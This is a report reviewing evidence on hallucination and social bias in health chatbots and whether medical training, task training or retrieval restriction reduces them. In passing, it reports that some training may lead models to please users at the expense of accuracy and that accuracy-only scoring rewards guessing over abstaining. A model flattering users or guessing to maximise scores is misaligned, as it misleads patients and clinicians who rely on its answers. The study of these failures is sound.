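# Hallucination and social bias in health chatbots: does specialising the model help?

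## Hallucination, social bias and the ways to specialise a health chatbot

A health chatbot is a program that answers medical questions in ordinary language. Almost all current ones run on a large language model, a system that learned to write by processing a very large amount of text. Their two well-known failings are hallucination, where they present false medical claims as true, and social bias, where they treat patients differently by race, sex, income or language without a clinical reason. Developers often respond by specialising the model, either by training it on medical text, training it for one clinical job, or restricting it to approved sources.

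Whether specialising a health chatbot helps depends on the method, because each method changes a different part of the system and a result for one does not carry over to the others. It also depends on whether the problem is hallucination (false statements) or social bias (unequal treatment). Researchers have measured hallucination far more often than social bias, and they know even less about what happens when actual patients use a specialised chatbot.

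### How a fluent answer can be false

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every option based on the text so far, picks one and adds it to the text. It learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next word across a vast collection of documents. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nobody labels the sentences in that collection true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to learn from. Later training makes it follow instructions and sound helpful, but the basic procedure does not include looking up facts.

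Grammar and tone follow regular patterns, so models rarely get them wrong. A particular fact may appear in the training text once or never, but the model will still produce a fluent sentence about it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained (declined to answer or admitted not knowing).

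### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is output that is false, or unsupported by the source the model was given, stated as if it were true. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the usual names for the two kinds of error. Factuality errors conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness errors conflict with the supplied text or instructions. Either can occur without the other. In The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025), Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the US hospital group Providence, described a false output that was faithful to its source. Someone had recorded a positive cancer result as negative, and an AI tool that read the notes kept repeating the mistake.

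Hallucination in health chatbots takes four main forms. The simplest is a false medical fact. In 2024 Google published a paper on Med-Gemini, its family of medical models, that included a sample finding of an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". There are no basilar ganglia; the basal ganglia are a region of the brain, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem. Google called this a misspelling, and later added that the model had picked up a common mis-transcription from its training data. Michael Pencina, chief data scientist at Duke Health, told The Verge that a hallucination was much more likely. Either way, the error counts as a hallucination by the definition used here, and it came from a model that Google had already specialised for medicine.

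An answer can also contradict the patient's own record. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, give the example of a model that recommends amoxicillin, a penicillin, to a patient whose notes list a severe penicillin allergy. The advice might be fine for another patient, so a checker who sees only the answer will miss the error. Milder cases are easy to overlook. In one they reproduce, a woman's original note recorded that she denied edema (swelling from trapped fluid, anywhere in the body), but the model's summary narrowed this to denying leg swelling.

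Chatbots can also invent citations. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, with web search switched off. Of the 300 references, 85 did not exist, though three of these carried an identifier that led to a real publication. Switching off search made this a hard test, and some chatbots don't invent references. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, a study of AI answers about surgery, five of nine models invented none.

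Faulty clinical reasoning is harder to identify, because each fact in the answer may be correct. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. One case was a 36-year-old with asthma who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health's explanation listed the slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In 28 of 32 responses to versions of this case, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, whereas the physicians who set the correct answers had chosen the emergency department.

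Researchers define hallucination differently, so two published hallucination rates may measure quite different things. *Can We Trust AI Doctors?* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes omissions, such as a reply about a cold that ignores the runny nose the user asked about. Kim and colleagues count any misleading medical content. Seifi and Seyfi count a typing error in a volume number, so they report a hallucination rate of 55% although only 28% of the references were invented. A 2026 scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, cites differing definitions as one reason for not pooling results.

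### Social bias and the other biases

Social bias is a difference in a model's output that is caused by a patient's social group and has no clinical justification. For example, a chatbot is biased if it takes chest pain less seriously because the patient is poor. Recommending amoxicillin over tetracycline for suspected Lyme disease because the patient is pregnant is not social bias, since pregnancy is a good clinical reason for that choice.

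Medicine also uses "bias" in an older sense, to mean cognitive biases, which are habits of judgement that cause errors whoever the patient is. A doctor may cling to a first impression (anchoring) or notice only what fits the working diagnosis (confirmation bias). Chatbot users have biases too, especially automation bias, the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right. Language models can produce similar patterns of error, though Kim and colleagues attribute these to statistical correlations in training data rather than to anything like human psychology.

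Ramaswamy and colleagues tested for both cognitive and social bias in one experiment. When the prompt mentioned that family or friends were playing the symptoms down, the share of borderline cases in which the triage advice shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. This is an anchoring effect, and it could affect anyone with a dismissive relative. Changing the patient's race had no significant effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, group the two kinds of bias together. They report that "cognitive-bias priming" altered recommendations in 81% of their fairness tests, a figure that readers could easily mistake for a rate of racial or sexual discrimination.

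An answer can be both biased and false, and kidney function is the standard example. Doctors estimate it with an equation based on a blood test. From 1999, the widely used equation also included whether the patient was Black, on the grounds that Black people have more muscle on average. According to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, this notion had no sound evidence and led doctors to overestimate Black patients' kidney function for decades, so these patients seemed less ill than they were. A consensus statement recommended race-free equations in 2021 (Mensah, 2026, *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*).

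Two years after that statement, *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four commercial chatbots with nine questions, each asked five times. When asked how to calculate kidney function, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes gave the race-based method and supported it with the false claim about muscle. The claim is a hallucination, and the method gives a Black patient a different result for no clinical reason. These models are long out of date, but their errors still matter for test design. The race-based kidney answers appeared whether or not the question mentioned race, while race-based answers about lung capacity appeared only when it did. A counterfactual test, which changes one social detail and checks whether the answer changes, would catch the lung problem but could miss the kidney problem, because that bias is in the formula itself.

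An answer can also be biased without being false. In the borderline cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote, two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable. A chatbot that always chose the more urgent level for white patients and the less urgent one for Black patients would never give a wrong answer in these cases, but it would still discriminate. A reviewer can often spot a hallucination in a single reply but has to compare replies to detect this kind of social bias, so the bias takes more work to measure.

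### Domain training, task training and restriction

Domain training is further training on broad medical text or medical questions, not aimed at any one task. The developer starts with a finished general-purpose model, called the base model, and trains it on material such as journal articles, guidelines or exam questions. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, so it can affect anything the model writes afterwards. The result is called a medical model. Kim and colleagues describe one such model, Meditron, which is openly released and was trained on large-scale biomedical data. Google's Med-PaLM 2 is another.

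Task training also changes the weights, but for one job or one property. A developer might collect patient descriptions paired with the right triage level and train the model to predict the level from the description. Alternatively, the developer can score the model's own answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OLAPH, a research system that Zhu and colleagues describe, uses the second method. The model generates answers to medical questions, automatic measures rank them, and training favours the higher-ranked ones. A related system, FaMeSumm, is designed to summarise medical text faithfully.

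Restriction limits what goes into the model or what may come out, without changing its weights. The developer can use fixed instructions, a list of permitted topics or a limited set of sources. Limiting the sources usually relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents and places them in the prompt so that the model answers from them. The model retains everything the base model learned, right or wrong, but readers can check its answers against the retrieved documents.

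OpenEvidence, a tool for healthcare professionals that answers with citations to the medical literature, is probably the best-known product of this type. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, had health librarians ask six chatbots for articles in August and September 2024. None of OpenEvidence's citations were invented, compared with 125 of 177 from ChatGPT and 10 of 334 from Perplexity, a general search chatbot. Perplexity has no medical focus, so fetching real documents may explain most of the gap between OpenEvidence and ChatGPT. The librarians also fault these tools for their lack of transparency, and an outsider cannot tell how much of OpenEvidence's behaviour comes from its sources and how much from any training its maker may have done.

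That problem is common with commercial products, which can combine all three methods. For example, Ramaswamy and colleagues could only suggest that ChatGPT Health "may incorporate" safeguards against bias that its base model lacks.

### Counting errors and silences

Suppose testers put the same 100 questions to two chatbots. Chatbot A answers all 100, and 20 of its answers are false. Chatbot B answers 70, abstains on 30, and 7 of its answers are false. B's rate of false answers per question asked is about a third of A's (7% against 20%). Its rate per answer given is half of A's (7 out of 70, or 10%, against 20%). B's coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 70% against A's 100%.

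The table compares these invented chatbots with two real general-purpose models, using figures OpenAI published for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions outside medicine.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 99% | 48% |
| False answers per question | 20% | 7% | 75% | 26% |
| False answers per answer given | 20% | 10% | 76% | 54% |
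| Correct answers per question | 80% | 63% | 24% | 22% |

A chatbot can lower its error rate per question just by declining to answer, and one that never answers scores zero. The error rate per answer given is harder to lower this way. If B were A with 30 questions skipped at random, about 14 of its 70 answers would be false and its rate would stay at 20%. B's rate is 10%, so it is either more accurate on the same questions or better at skipping those it would get wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini shows why both rates are needed. It made about a third as many errors per question as o4-mini, but more than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

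Plain accuracy, in the bottom row, ranks A above B. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring rewards guessing, and they propose subtracting points for errors and telling the model the penalty in advance. With a penalty of one point per false answer, A still leads by 60 to 56, but with a penalty of three points, B leads by 42 to 20. B overtakes A when the penalty for a false answer exceeds about 1.3 times the credit for a correct one. Most people would set the penalty well above that for a question about drug doses. But abstaining can also cause harm if the person who gets no answer has symptoms that need urgent care.

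The choice of denominator can change an error rate substantially, even when nobody disputes the errors. In the librarians' test, 42% of the citations from Microsoft's Copilot were invented. After Ettien and colleagues removed duplicates, the figure was 73%, because Copilot repeated its real citations far more often than its invented ones. Correct answers can also be marked wrong because the reference list left them out, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out.

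### Why the base model is the right opponent

To measure the effect of specialising, testers need to compare the specialised model with its own base model, using the same questions, instructions, settings and grading. The difference in results is the effect of specialising plus some chance variation, which repeated runs can reveal. To test a restriction, they need to compare the same model with and without it.

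A ranking of unrelated models cannot isolate that effect, because the models also differ in size, age, training text and much else. The three models that Seifi and Seyfi tested are all general-purpose, yet they invented 8%, 27% and 50% of their references. If the best of them had been a medical model, its medical training would have looked like the obvious explanation. Test conditions matter as much. Grok 4, which invented half its references in that test, invented none in *Trust, truth and transparency*, where the subject and set-up were different.

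A medical model can beat its base model and still be worse than a newer general-purpose one, so a paired comparison is not enough for a hospital to decide what to buy.

### MedQA, HealthBench and LLM judges

Many comparisons rely on two public tests. One is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. It is easy to mark but can barely distinguish between strong models any more. The 16 models that Pan and colleagues tested had a median score of 86%, and newer ones have come out since. MedQA also measures hallucination only indirectly, because a model choosing from a list of options has no chance to invent a reference or contradict a patient's record, and models usually get no credit for declining to answer.

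HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to real use. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each with criteria written by physicians. Some criteria describe what a good reply should do, such as sending the user to an emergency department, and others describe what it should avoid, such as prescribing antibiotics. Pan and colleagues tested models on 192 of these conversations, and the best, OpenAI's o3, scored only 42%. Google's medical model MedGemma ranked higher than it had on MedQA, and GPT-4o ranked considerably lower, so a medical model may outperform a general one on one test but not on the other.

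Good benchmark results do not guarantee safe advice either. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, which includes emergency cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues nevertheless found that the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to versions of two emergencies, asthma and a complication of diabetes. It never made that mistake in a further 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke.

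Physicians are slow and expensive graders of free-text answers, so testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads each answer and decides whether it meets the criteria or contains a false claim. HealthBench uses this method. The judge can sound convincing when it is wrong, so its grades are most trustworthy when clinicians have graded some of the same answers and agreed with it. Pan and colleagues checked their automated system against board-certified clinicians and report high agreement.

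## What surveys and systematic reviews conclude

Literature reviews often recommend specialised training as a remedy for hallucination, but they contain very little evidence that it works. The most precise figure they give, a 15–25% reduction, does not appear to come from medical models. The main systematic review of demographic bias includes no study that tried medical training as a remedy. There is better evidence for retrieval, although those figures are also hard to trace.

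### From general surveys to medical ones

The early surveys of hallucination covered language models in general. Zhu and colleagues cite two of them, by Ji and colleagues (2023) and Huang and colleagues (2023), for the usual division into factuality and faithfulness errors. Zhu and colleagues argue that this division misses what matters most in a clinic, and propose dividing errors into consistency and completeness errors instead. Consistency errors contradict the medical evidence and correspond to misdiagnoses. Completeness errors leave out an important finding or bury it in irrelevant material, and correspond to missed diagnoses.

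In their survey, Zhu and colleagues list the absence of domain-specific training among the causes of medical hallucination. But they also cite Med-HALT, a 2023 benchmark of medical hallucination, as evidence that a model may be worse at avoiding hallucination after further training on example answers or human ratings. They suggest that such training can lead a model to produce answers that please the user at the expense of accuracy. However, the models they list for Med-HALT, such as GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Falcon, were all general-purpose. The Med-HALT evidence therefore concerns the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, and it may not apply to training on medical text.

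### Where the 15–25% figure comes from

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review by Basu and Huynh (2026), contains the most detailed claims about remedies. They searched six databases for work published between January 2019 and April 2025, found 427 records and kept 44 studies, of which 18 dealt with retrieval and 10 with specialised training. They rated 11 of the 44 as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. They did not pool the results because the designs and measures differed too much, and they note that most studies gave qualitative assessments without standard measurements.

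They nevertheless give a percentage range for each strategy in a column headed "Reduction in Hallucinations". In the text, they describe several of these ranges as something other than reductions in hallucinations.

| Strategy | Listed "reduction" | What the text describes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 30–50% | Fewer factual errors than the same kind of model without retrieval |
| Knowledge graphs (structured databases of medical facts) | 25–45% | Lower hallucination rates |
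| Self-checking by the model | 20–35% | Higher factual accuracy |
| Specialised training | 15–25% | Fewer hallucinations, for contrastive learning only |
| Review by human experts | 85–95% | Overall accuracy |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke errors) | 20–40% | Better detection of hallucinations |

Ranking the strategies by this column would be a mistake. The row for human review is an example. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and expert review raises that to 95%, errors fall by three quarters, not by 95%. Red teaming finds errors but removes none until somebody acts on the findings.

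Basu and Huynh's category of specialised training includes training on medical datasets, training on doctors' ratings and teaching a model to say "I don't know", but their text gives the 15–25% range only for contrastive learning, in which developers show a model true and false material side by side and train it to favour the true. This is task training aimed at factual accuracy alone, so even a well-supported figure would not show whether a medical model hallucinates less than its base model. Basu and Huynh give no figure for training on medical datasets, but they report that several studies discussed it as important, and they cite another review that named fine-tuning as a key method.

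The main text cites no study for the 15–25% figure. It cites two papers on contrastive learning, but neither tested a health chatbot. In the older paper, *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022) worked with BART, a small language model, and conversations about Wikipedia topics. They replaced details in true statements with false ones, for example changing the footballer Thierry Henry's birthplace from Paris to Montreal. They then trained the model to make the true words more likely and the false ones less likely.

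Sun and colleagues report improvements of roughly 5–15% over earlier models of the same type on automatic measures, such as how many words a reply shares with a reference answer. Three experts also judged the replies for factual accuracy. On topics that had appeared in training, they rated 89% of the new model's replies factual, compared with 76% for BART, which is 17% more factual replies or 54% fewer non-factual ones. On unfamiliar topics the figures were 87% and 82%, which is 6% more factual replies or 28% fewer non-factual ones. Only the 17% falls within the range in the review, and it is a gain in accuracy rather than a reduction in hallucinations.

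In the other paper, *Iter-AHMCL*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two guide versions of a model, one to be more truthful and one to be less so, then adjusted the model's internal representations towards the first and away from the second. They tested the result on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, a minority of them about health. On the multiple-choice version, accuracy rose from 32% to 51% for Llama 2, from 28% to 31% for Alpaca and from 22% to 27% for Llama 3. The number of wrong answers fell by about 29%, 5% and 7% respectively, so none of the reductions is between 15% and 25%.

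The gains are also probably inflated, because Wu and colleagues used TruthfulQA during training to choose the best version of each model and then reported scores on the same test. Basu and Huynh write that the method has "particular benefits for security in healthcare AI applications", but the experiments included no clinical task and no attack on the model.

Basu and Huynh may have meant both papers only as background, since their criteria excluded hallucination research with no relevance to healthcare. In that case, the origin of the 15–25% figure is even less clear. The figure should not be quoted as the effect of medical training.

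### Retrieval has more studies behind it

The 30–50% range for retrieval is at least for the right comparison, between a model with retrieval and a model without it on medical questions. But the main text again cites no study for the range, and the retrieval studies it discusses measured different things. One tested long answers to patients' questions about eye conditions, another tested models that interpret medical images, and a third tested structured outputs. There is no obvious way to average their results, because a false sentence in a long answer is not the same unit as a wrong entry in a structured record.

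Basu and Huynh also write that a 2024 paper by Gadiko "demonstrated" that retrieval reduces hallucinations that conflict with medical facts. The November 2026 scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, criticises the paper's limited detail about methods and classifies it as theory or opinion, which cannot supply a measured reduction.

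The 2026 scoping review covers a longer period but includes fewer experiments. It searched four databases for work published from 2018 to July 2026, found 2,051 records and kept 21 sources. Only five were empirical. The other sixteen were reviews, conceptual papers and opinion pieces, which it did not use to judge whether remedies work.

Two of the five experiments tested retrieval, and it improved results in both. In one, a urology system with retrieval gave a better answer than the baseline model in 88.5% of cases. In the other, retrieval improved the factual accuracy of models that interpret medical images by 43.8%. Neither figure is a hallucination rate, although the second falls within the 30–50% range. An answer can be better because it is more complete or better organised and still contain false statements. Still, the urology comparison comes closer to testing restriction than anything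 in these reviews comes to testing domain training.

Only one of the five experiments, by Kim and colleagues, compared medical models with general-purpose ones. The general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.9% and Google's medical model MedGemma scored 61.9%. The scoping review concludes that relying on a medical model alone may not ensure safety. That is reasonable advice, but Google did not make MedGemma from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap does not show how medical training affected MedGemma. Of the remaining two experiments, one compared eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy cases and the other tested ways to make an educational assistant more reliable.

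Both reviews also draw on Kim and colleagues, the medical image study, Gadiko, and a 2023 article by Hatem and colleagues about the risks of AI hallucination. When the reviews agree, this is partly because they use the same papers.

### Accuracy gains and hallucination

*Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care* (Leiser, Guse and Sunyaev, 2025) gives the strongest endorsement of domain-specific models, concluding that they "improve performance and correctness". The review covers 114 papers, selected from 1,842 results in a January 2024 search of PubMed and two preprint servers. As one example, it cites a study in which small domain-specific models often matched or beat much larger general-purpose ones.

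These gains are in accuracy. Of the 114 papers, 89 examined whether models gave correct answers and only nine examined hallucination. Leiser and colleagues state that the papers they found evaluated hallucination only in general-purpose models. Their review therefore has no data on whether medical models hallucinate less, although a reader could easily assume that "correctness" includes hallucination.

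Many of the gains also come from a kind of model that cannot serve as a chatbot by itself. Leiser and colleagues found the best predictive performance in medical versions of BERT, a Google language model that reads a whole passage at once and is typically used to label or sort text. For example, a BERT model might be used to label scan reports by whether they describe cancer. Its labels can be wrong, but it does not write paragraphs, so it cannot invent a reference or a dose. Even for these tasks, the comparison between BERT and GPT models rests on 13 papers, and the differences were often marginal.

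Zhu and colleagues also use accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination in their survey, which tabulates results for seven methods of reducing hallucination in text models. One is HALO, a retrieval method that raised ChatGPT's accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions from 44% to 65%. This is a large improvement, but multiple-choice accuracy is only an indirect measure of hallucination.

Other entries in the table measure improvement differently. Doctors judged that FaMeSumm, a system for summarising medical text, produced 16% more faithful summaries than GPT-3. OLAPH, which trains a model on its own best-scoring answers, brought the medical model BioMistral close to GPT-4's level. Both results are encouraging for task training, but the comparisons are with GPT-3 and GPT-4, not with the base models. Zhu and colleagues decline to rank the methods, because the studies used different datasets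 and different versions of the models they compared against.

### What the bias review found

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, searched five databases for peer-reviewed studies published between January 2018 and July 2024 and kept 24 of the 863 records they found. They report that 22 of the 24 studies found bias, including 15 of the 16 that looked at gender and 10 of the 11 that looked at race or ethnicity.

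Bias does seem to be common, but the review's own summary table shows that these counts are too high. It lists four studies, not two, as finding no bias or only minimal bias. Two of the four are among the 11 studies of race and ethnicity and found no significant bias, so the count for race cannot be 10 of 11. A third study of the 11 found no significant racial bias in GPT-4's diagnoses, but it found that GPT-4 recommended urgent care more often to older people. Omar and colleagues also warn that journals are less likely to publish studies that find no bias, which would further raise the proportion of published studies that report it.

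The word "medical" in the title also describes some of the studies only loosely. Several tested general-purpose models on tasks that have little to do with patients, such as advising students or choosing adjectives for men and women in Spanish. Another tested LegalBERT, which the review calls a medical legal model, although the original paper's title describes only legal language models. These studies are useful evidence that language models absorb stereotypes, but weaker evidence about how a chatbot would treat a patient.

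ClinicalBERT is the only clinical model in the review. Researchers used it to extract seizure outcomes from patients' records and found little bias in the model. The extracted data showed worse outcomes among patients with public insurance or from poorer areas, but this is a disparity among the patients, not social bias in the model. One model that extracts information from notes is weak evidence about medical chatbots.

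Seven of the 24 studies tried to reduce bias, and Omar and colleagues report that six succeeded. Four used prompting, such as giving the model more context or asking for more varied patients in teaching cases. The other three used debiasing algorithms, which alter a model so that its predictions depend less on words associated with a social group. One algorithm reduced a measure of gender bias in BERT by 63.9%. None of the three algorithms was tested on a chatbot or a medical model, and none of the seven studies tried to reduce bias through medical training.

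Omar and colleagues report that researchers used prompts to make chatbot translations of kidney transplant information more culturally sensitive for Hispanic patients. They explain this method in their results section, but in their discussion they call it "fine-tuning AI chatbots". In this report's terms, it is restriction through instructions, so the finding is not evidence that further training reduces bias.

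### Definitions and old models

The reviews disagree on what to count. Omar and colleagues define demographic bias as systematic variation in output by characteristics such as gender, race or age. This definition includes clinically justified variation, although they acknowledge that some differences between the sexes are warranted.

Hallucination measures have a similar problem. Basu and Huynh describe the MediHall Score, which gives 0 for an invented or missed disease, 0.3 for the wrong type of disease, 0.6 for a wrong detail such as size or location, and 1 for a correct statement. A model that stopped inventing diseases and instead put real ones in the wrong place would improve from 0 to 0.6, although every statement would still be false. The score is useful because an invented disease is usually worse than a misplaced one, but a higher score cannot be compared with a fall in the number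 of false statements.

The models tested are also old. GPT-3.5 was by far the most common model in the papers Leiser and colleagues reviewed, and most of the studies in the bias review used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or earlier systems. Even the scoping review that searched up to July 2026 found no experiment more recent than 2025. Medical training may have given weak models knowledge that newer general-purpose models already have. If so, the accuracy gains would shrink or disappear for newer models. The reviews offer no test of this, because none reports hallucination rates for both a medical model and its base model.

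## Why specialised training could reduce or increase these failures

Further training can make a model more reliable if it reinforces facts that the model recalls unreliably, or if it teaches the model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. But training on many unfamiliar facts tends to impair the model's recall of some facts it had already learned, and training that doesn't reward abstaining teaches it to guess. There are plausible ways that further training could affect social bias, but there are few experiments, and the most detailed one examined a general-purpose model.

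### The case for specialised training

The simplest argument for specialised training is that general-purpose models lack some medical knowledge. Their training text may mention a rare metabolic disease only a few times. A medical collection can cover the same disease in case reports, guidelines and exam questions, so training on it repeats each fact in different words.

Giving the model a narrower job should also reduce hallucination. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination lists questions that differ greatly from the training data as one cause of error. The developer of a triage chatbot knows roughly what users will type and can collect similar examples for training.

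Clinicians can write training examples that teach facts and good habits, such as asking how long a fever has lasted before suggesting a cause. They can also correct popular misconceptions that the model picked up from the web. Developers can reward accuracy directly, although *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model trained with such a reward, concludes that the reward mainly kept the model within what it already knew. Training can improve what a model knows while worsening how it responds when it doesn't know, or the reverse.

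### Why models guess

A model that wrote only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, by checking which ones it gives a high probability. Writing only true statements is therefore at least as hard as sorting them from false ones. OpenAI researchers proved that when false options far outnumber true ones, a newly pretrained model's rate of false output is at least about twice its rate of sorting mistakes.

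Some facts are very hard to sort because no pattern connects them. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. For facts like these, the proof shows that the rate of false answers should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. The limit depends on this share because it is a standard estimate of how much the text left out altogether. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier version of the argument, which did not cover abstention.

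Much of medicine follows patterns, so someone who knows that a drug is a beta blocker can predict most of its effects. But the gene behind a rare syndrome is more like a person's birthday, which no pattern predicts and a model has to memorise. By this argument, training on medical text should help most when the text repeats such facts many times, and a single extra mention in a textbook may do little.

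The limit applies to models whose probabilities match the patterns in their training text, as newly pretrained models' probabilities usually do. It does not make hallucination inevitable. OpenAI's researchers point out that a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. A program restricted to this extreme would never hallucinate if its database were correct.

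Later training could teach a model to abstain, but plain accuracy scores reward guessing. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. OpenAI's researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. A developer who keeps whichever version of a medical model scores highest on MedQA may therefore be selecting for guessing.

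The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a false answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the model has an 80% chance of being right, answering scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If it has a 70% chance, answering scores an average of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so the model should abstain.

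The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time will still answer, and will lose an average of 0.2 points per answer. Medical training that teaches a model more facts but also makes it overconfident could therefore give patients more false answers.

### Known and unknown facts

Many later studies build on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model now long out of date, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

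They first sorted the facts by asking the model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. A fact was "highly known" if the model's top answer was always right and "maybe known" if it was sometimes right. It was "weakly known" if the top answer was never right but random sampling sometimes produced the right one. The remaining facts, about 36%, were "unknown" because the model never gave the right answer.

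They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside those sets. The model learned the unknown examples more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy peaked when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest. With an even mix, accuracy dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% at the end of training. With only unknown facts, it dropped from 37.5% to 25.8%. Even on highly known facts, accuracy fell from 96% to 56%.

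Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, but the model then learned few of the new facts. This is a drawback for developers who use medical training to add knowledge.

More encouragingly, training on maybe-known facts gave 70% accuracy on other maybe-known facts, compared with 60% after training on highly known ones. A large general-purpose model has probably seen most of what is in a medical textbook, so medical training may help mainly by making maybe-known facts easier to recall.

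Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. That is about 36 correct answers and 22 false ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 and 57 with the original answers. In medicine, avoiding 35 false answers would usually be worth losing seven correct ones.

### Similar names and lost facts

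Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In a small Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when they trained the model only on known facts.

To find the cause, the researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes for names. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million with codes lowered it by at most 4. The model learned the new facts perfectly in both cases, so a lack of capacity alone does not explain the loss.

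Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. For example, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Medicine could be especially prone to this because many drugs have similar names, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. But the experiments used place names, so the effect on drug names is a guess.

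The damage is at least partly avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues tried self-distillation, which penalises a model when its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. They also tried updating only the attention layers, which move information between words. This protected the old facts too, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Both methods also reduced the loss on a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. Two developers could therefore train the same base model on the same medical text and get quite different hallucination rates.

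Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *Stick to What You Know*. They split the answers in a general training set into single claims and asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, several questions about each claim to see whether the model could recall it. They then trained three versions of the model, varying the share of claims requiring factual knowledge that the base model could recall, and asked each version for biographies of 500 people.

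| Known claims in training | Share of claims supported by the source | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 40% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training only on known claims made the biographies more accurate, but the model refused to write 214 of them and gave far fewer true claims in total. When half the training claims were unknown, the model did about as badly as when all of them were. If medical training has the same effect, removing some of the unfamiliar claims may not be enough.

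A model can also seem to have learned new facts when it has only learned to answer familiar questions. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers about a software library. The model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but these closely resembled the training questions. The researchers then tested it on 39 function names from the library in four stages, dropping each name when the model failed. The model could describe 23 of the functions, but it could name only nine of those from a description. It chose the right name from a list of similar ones for only one of the nine, and then failed the last test, a question about how that function resembled one in another product.

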